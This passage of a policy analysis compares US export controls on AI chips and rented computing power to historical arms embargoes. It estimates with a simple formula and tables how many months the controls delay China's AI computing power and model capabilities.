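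Tan gives two further reasons for restraint. Renting chips to Chinese companies may let American intelligence agencies see what they are building, especially when an American company runs the data centre. Washington could also save a cut-off for a crisis, since it can use that threat only once. China can also retaliate. It makes 93% of the world's rare-earth magnets, and in 2025 it restricted rare-earth exports after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

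Tan largely fails to weigh one drawback of holding the threat in reserve. Chinese companies keep every model they train in the meantime, so a cut-off in a crisis would not affect those models. Outsiders cannot judge the intelligence argument because nobody has published what the agencies learn.

### How services compare with the embargoes that held

AI services and rented computing power best meet the condition that embargoed goods should stop working without fresh supplies. Iraq's tanks took years to wear out, whereas a customer loses the use of a rented cluster as soon as the operator closes the account. Verification is also easier than for weapons or smuggled chips, since the supplier runs the equipment and can check the customer again at any time. But suppliers may choose not to check, because a data centre earns money from a Chinese tenant, much as an arms factory earned money from a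 buyer with doubtful papers.

Many companies rent out chips, but a few American companies design nearly all of the best ones, so the rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract. Only a handful of developers offer the strongest closed models. However, resellers can increase the number of sellers, as arms brokers did.

Host countries have not agreed to the rule. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, but it was asking businesses how the rule would affect them. The situation resembles the Soviet gas pipeline dispute more than the Toshiba case. In the pipeline dispute, European governments resisted American rules they had not accepted. Washington has more leverage this time, because the data centres need American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will consider import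 restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. The Security Council punished Liberia for a similar offence, but Malaysia and Singapore are far more valuable trading partners than Liberia.

Payments for rented computing power are easier to trace than those in the arms trade of the 1990s, because a customer pays repeatedly for years, whereas a smuggler needs to be paid only once. The United States has threatened foreign banks over payments for electronics going to Russia, but not over payments for rented computing power. Doing so could expose some shell customers that look plausible on paper, but it could also frighten banks away from legitimate data centres.

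The main weakness of denying these services is that Chinese companies have substitutes. A company that loses access to a finished model can use a domestic one that is some months behind. One that loses access to rented chips can buy Chinese chips, apply for licensed H200s or go to a smuggler. If the new rule works, it could increase smuggling, as the halt to H20 sales may have done. Chinese companies would then replace some of the computing power they lose in Malaysian data centres with servers smuggled into China.

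## How far does a control that leaks still slow its target?

A control can let a lot through and still delay its target by many months. Based on 2026 figures, the American controls have probably left China's supply of AI computing power five to eighteen months behind where it would otherwise be. The delay in Chinese models' capabilities is shorter, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips. These estimates depend heavily on how many chips China would have bought without the controls, which nobody can observe.

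### Raising the cost

Cortright and colleagues argue that an embargo that leaks can still work if it makes weapons expensive enough. Black-market suppliers charge for the risks they take, so a target with a fixed budget gets fewer weapons. After the price rise reported on the Kosovo border in 1998, the same money would buy a twentieth as many rifles. The expense may also make a government more willing to settle. Cortright and colleagues compare leaky embargoes to American air surveillance in Latin America, which greatly reduced unregistered drug flights, although drugs still reached the United States.

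A leaky embargo doesn't always raise its target's costs in time to matter. Costs don't rise if nobody enforces the embargo, as in Somalia, where the UN committee rarely met and rifles stayed cheap. They rise too late if the target has already stocked up. Ethiopia and Eritrea spent about $1 billion on arms in the two years before their war, and the Security Council imposed its embargo only after the fighting had begun. Smugglers can also keep their costs down by moving. When Belgium tightened its checks, Victor Bout took his air-cargo company to the United Arab Emirates, and when Britain put pressure on the Emirates, the company moved ten miles to the next emirate.

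Finally, some targets can pay the higher price, which is the main difficulty in applying the argument to AI chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). A higher price matters less to such a buyer than how many chips arrive and when.

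### From a shortfall to a delay

An invented example shows how to turn a shortfall into a delay. A country would have bought 1,000,000 AI chips. Because of an export control, it gets only 150,000 through smugglers, while its own factories make the equivalent of another 200,000. The leak rate is 15%, but with substitution the country has 35% of what it wanted. If its supply then grows at a steady rate, the time it needs to reach the level it wanted is:

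*delay in years = ln(1 ÷ share obtained) ÷ ln(yearly growth)*

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate the delay is ln(1 ÷ 0.35) ÷ ln(2.5), where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to 1.15 years, or about 14 months. Growth of 2.5-fold a year means doubling about every nine months, so each halving of the share adds about nine months to the delay.

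Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Starting value | Delay if halved | Delay if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 150,000 | 17 months | 9 months |
| Home production | 200,000 | 18 months | 8 months |
| Chips the country would have bought | 1,000,000 | 5 months | 23 months |
| Time that computing power takes to double | 9 months | 7 months | 27 months |

Doubling the number of smuggled chips cuts the delay by only about a third. Domestic production matters slightly more because it starts from a larger base. The estimated delay is most sensitive to how many chips the country would have bought without the control and how fast computing power is growing, and better customs work would not reveal either.

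The formula assumes that the target's supply grows as fast as everyone else's. If its supply stays flat while the rest of the world's keeps growing, its lag increases by a year every year.

### China's computing power in 2026

ChinaTalk estimates that China has the use of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague who worked separately, starting from the computing power that Chinese models need, arrived at almost the same total. The estimate has four parts:

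| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Extra delay if China lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2 months |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 2 months |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 5 months |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 6 months |

The last column applies the formula to the central estimates. It assumes that China could not replace the lost source with another. The result doesn't depend on how much China would have bought without controls, because that number cancels out when one delay is subtracted from another. On these figures, cutting off rented chips would delay China more than ending smuggling would.

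ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because signals take time to travel that far. A reader objected that China's limits on sending users' data abroad are a likelier obstacle. The reader is probably right to discount distance, since Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia.

Other counts broadly support the total. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives a Chinese figure of 788 EFLOPS (billion billion operations a second) for June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, that would reach ChinaTalk's later figure of 1.36 million, which covers legal imports and Chinese-made chips, in about seven months. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, close to ChinaTalk's share without rented chips. With rented chips, China has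 about 14% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's operating supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

To get the delay, one still has to guess what share of the world total China would have had without controls:

| China's share without controls | Delay if it has 1.8 million | Delay if it has 2.8 million | Delay if it has 4.8 million |
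|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 10 months | 5 months | None |
| A third | 17 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| Half | 22 months | 17 months | 10 months |

The figure is probably below half, given how much American companies have spent on data centres, but it may be above a fifth if China would also have built a large chip industry with Western machines.

These totals mostly describe chips delivered before 2026, and the lag seems to be growing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had at the start of the year, while Huawei will produce 880,000. If Huawei makes 80% of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, all Chinese factories together will add about 1.1 million. Smuggling would add another 312,000 if it continued at the level ChinaTalk estimates for 2025. With a small number of licensed chips, China would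 get about 1.5 million, or 31% of what it would have had if it took a fifth of Nvidia's and Huawei's combined output. That is a delay of 15 months, compared with 10 months by the same calculation for the older stock. Neither figure counts rented chips.

### The licensed chips that mostly did not arrive

American licences could have shortened the delay a good deal. Companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Most were H200s, or AMD's equivalent, each roughly equal to one H100 in arithmetic speed. By the formula, delivering the approved chips would have cut China's delay by three or four months, and delivering all the requested chips would have cut it by about ten. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*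 calculates that three million H200s would exceed what China could make for itself until at least 2028.

Few of the approved chips seem to be in use in mainland China, largely because of Chinese policy. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each.

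### Chipmaking tools and memory

The limits on chipmaking tools and memory matter so much because China's own factories could eventually make smuggling and licences less important. The densest chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost over $100 million each and come only from ASML, a Dutch company. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep these machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019 and would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. Without the machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030.

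For now, memory is the tighter limit. AI processors work alongside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data fast enough to keep them busy. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the months before American controls on HBM took effect, much as some governments bought weapons before an embargo. Epoch AI's central estimate of Huawei's 2026 output shows how much it still depends on that stockpile:

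- 750,000 chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make.
- 430,000 use stockpiled foreign HBM, which smuggled supplies helped to stretch.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

The stockpile should run out in 2026. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, while Nvidia's output would approach 100 million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its 2028 output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

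The forecast for 2030 is less favorable to the controls. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Its output would have grown at least twelvefold in two years, much faster than the recent world rate, so China would begin to catch up. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten the controls on chipmaking machines and parts (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

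H100-equivalents may understate even the present gap, because they measure theoretical speed and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. But Huawei's chips compare better on how fast they move data to and from memory, which matters more for answering users than for training a model. Huawei can also link thousands of weak chips into one system. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. Its capacity is about 7% of that of the largest American site.

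### Do controls build up the target's own industry?

South Africa built an arms industry under embargo, and some analysts think the chip controls are leading China to build its own chip industry in the same way. Huawei's AI chip sales are set to rise at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Chinese AI companies that can't get Nvidia's chips have to get Huawei's working, and along the way they find faults that Huawei can then fix. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic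 chips.

The controls have also steered Chinese research towards tools they don't cover. Huawei plans to make up for its less dense chips by stacking layers of circuits, and many of the machines that bond the layers are free of export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. But Huawei's first stacked AI chip is not due until 2030, two years after Nvidia's, and Nvidia's layers will be denser.

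Critics of the backfire argument say China would have pursued self-reliance anyway. The Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. IFP argues that selling American chips to China would barely slow Huawei, because Beijing can create demand for Huawei's chips by restricting imports, and because controls on chipmaking tools limit how many Huawei can make.

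China's treatment of the H200 supports that view. Once the United States allowed sales, Chinese companies had a reason to go back to Nvidia, but their government held most of the chips at the border. Chinese policy is therefore now at least partly responsible for Huawei's protected market. The earlier American bans may have encouraged that policy, since a country that has been cut off once has good reason to fear it will happen again. If so, renewed sales would do little to reverse the bans' effect.

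Controls on finished chips probably give Chinese chipmakers customers, but controls on chipmaking tools and memory keep them from meeting that demand. The two kinds of control therefore work better together than either would alone. In the short run, extra demand for Huawei's chips can't raise output much while memory and tools limit production. The money and software experience that demand brings may matter more after 2030, when those limits could ease.

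Chinese developers are still short of good chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese companies will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, though they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost. AI Frontiers cites reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips were sitting idle in 2025. Many were in badly run data centres, often owned by state companies, so they did little to relieve the shortage at the leading developers.

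It is harder to tell whether scarcity made Chinese models more efficient. DeepSeek had good reason to save computing power, and its early models were unusually cheap to train. But American developers with far more chips have economised too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Scarcity may have led developers to some ideas sooner, but they clearly look for savings even when chips are plentiful.

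### What better algorithms do to the delay

Algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This weakens controls on chips, because a developer with a third of the hardware can reach a given level of ability once methods are three times as efficient. If the target's methods improve as fast as everyone else's, the formula becomes:

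*delay in ability = ln(1 ÷ share obtained) ÷ ln(growth in computing power × growth in efficiency)*

The country in the invented example, with 35% of the chips it wanted, was 14 months behind in computing power. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, the two together grow 7.5-fold, and the country is only about six months behind in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would put the delay at under five months.

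The delay could be shorter still for a country copying abilities that others have already demonstrated. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the computing power needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates the delay is about three months. A commenter on LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers had used enormous amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less. Without those two models, the commenter expected a rate close to earlier estimates of about threefold per year.

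The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best closed American ones, which fits the calculation that includes algorithms better than the one that doesn't. This is weak evidence, because distillation also helps Chinese developers catch up, and a shortage of chips is only one possible reason for the remaining gap.

Chips still matter when algorithms improve, because finding better algorithms takes computing power too. Researchers have to test many ideas, often at considerable scale, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as driven by spending on computing power, so a slowdown in spending also slows progress. A country short of chips could then fall behind in algorithms as well, unless it can copy them from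 papers, former employees or published models.

Some methods also help large developers more than small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites research showing that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains a larger advantage over its predecessor as developers scale it up. A developer with few chips would therefore benefit less from using it.

A chip shortage also limits how much work a country can get out of its models. If two countries have equally good models and equally efficient software, but one has a third as many chips, it can run about a third as many copies. A better algorithm available to both doesn't change that ratio. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as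 much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but revenue is a poor measure of the shortage because lower prices and free models explain part of the difference. Even after a country builds a capable AI agent, a chip control is likely to keep limiting how many it can run.
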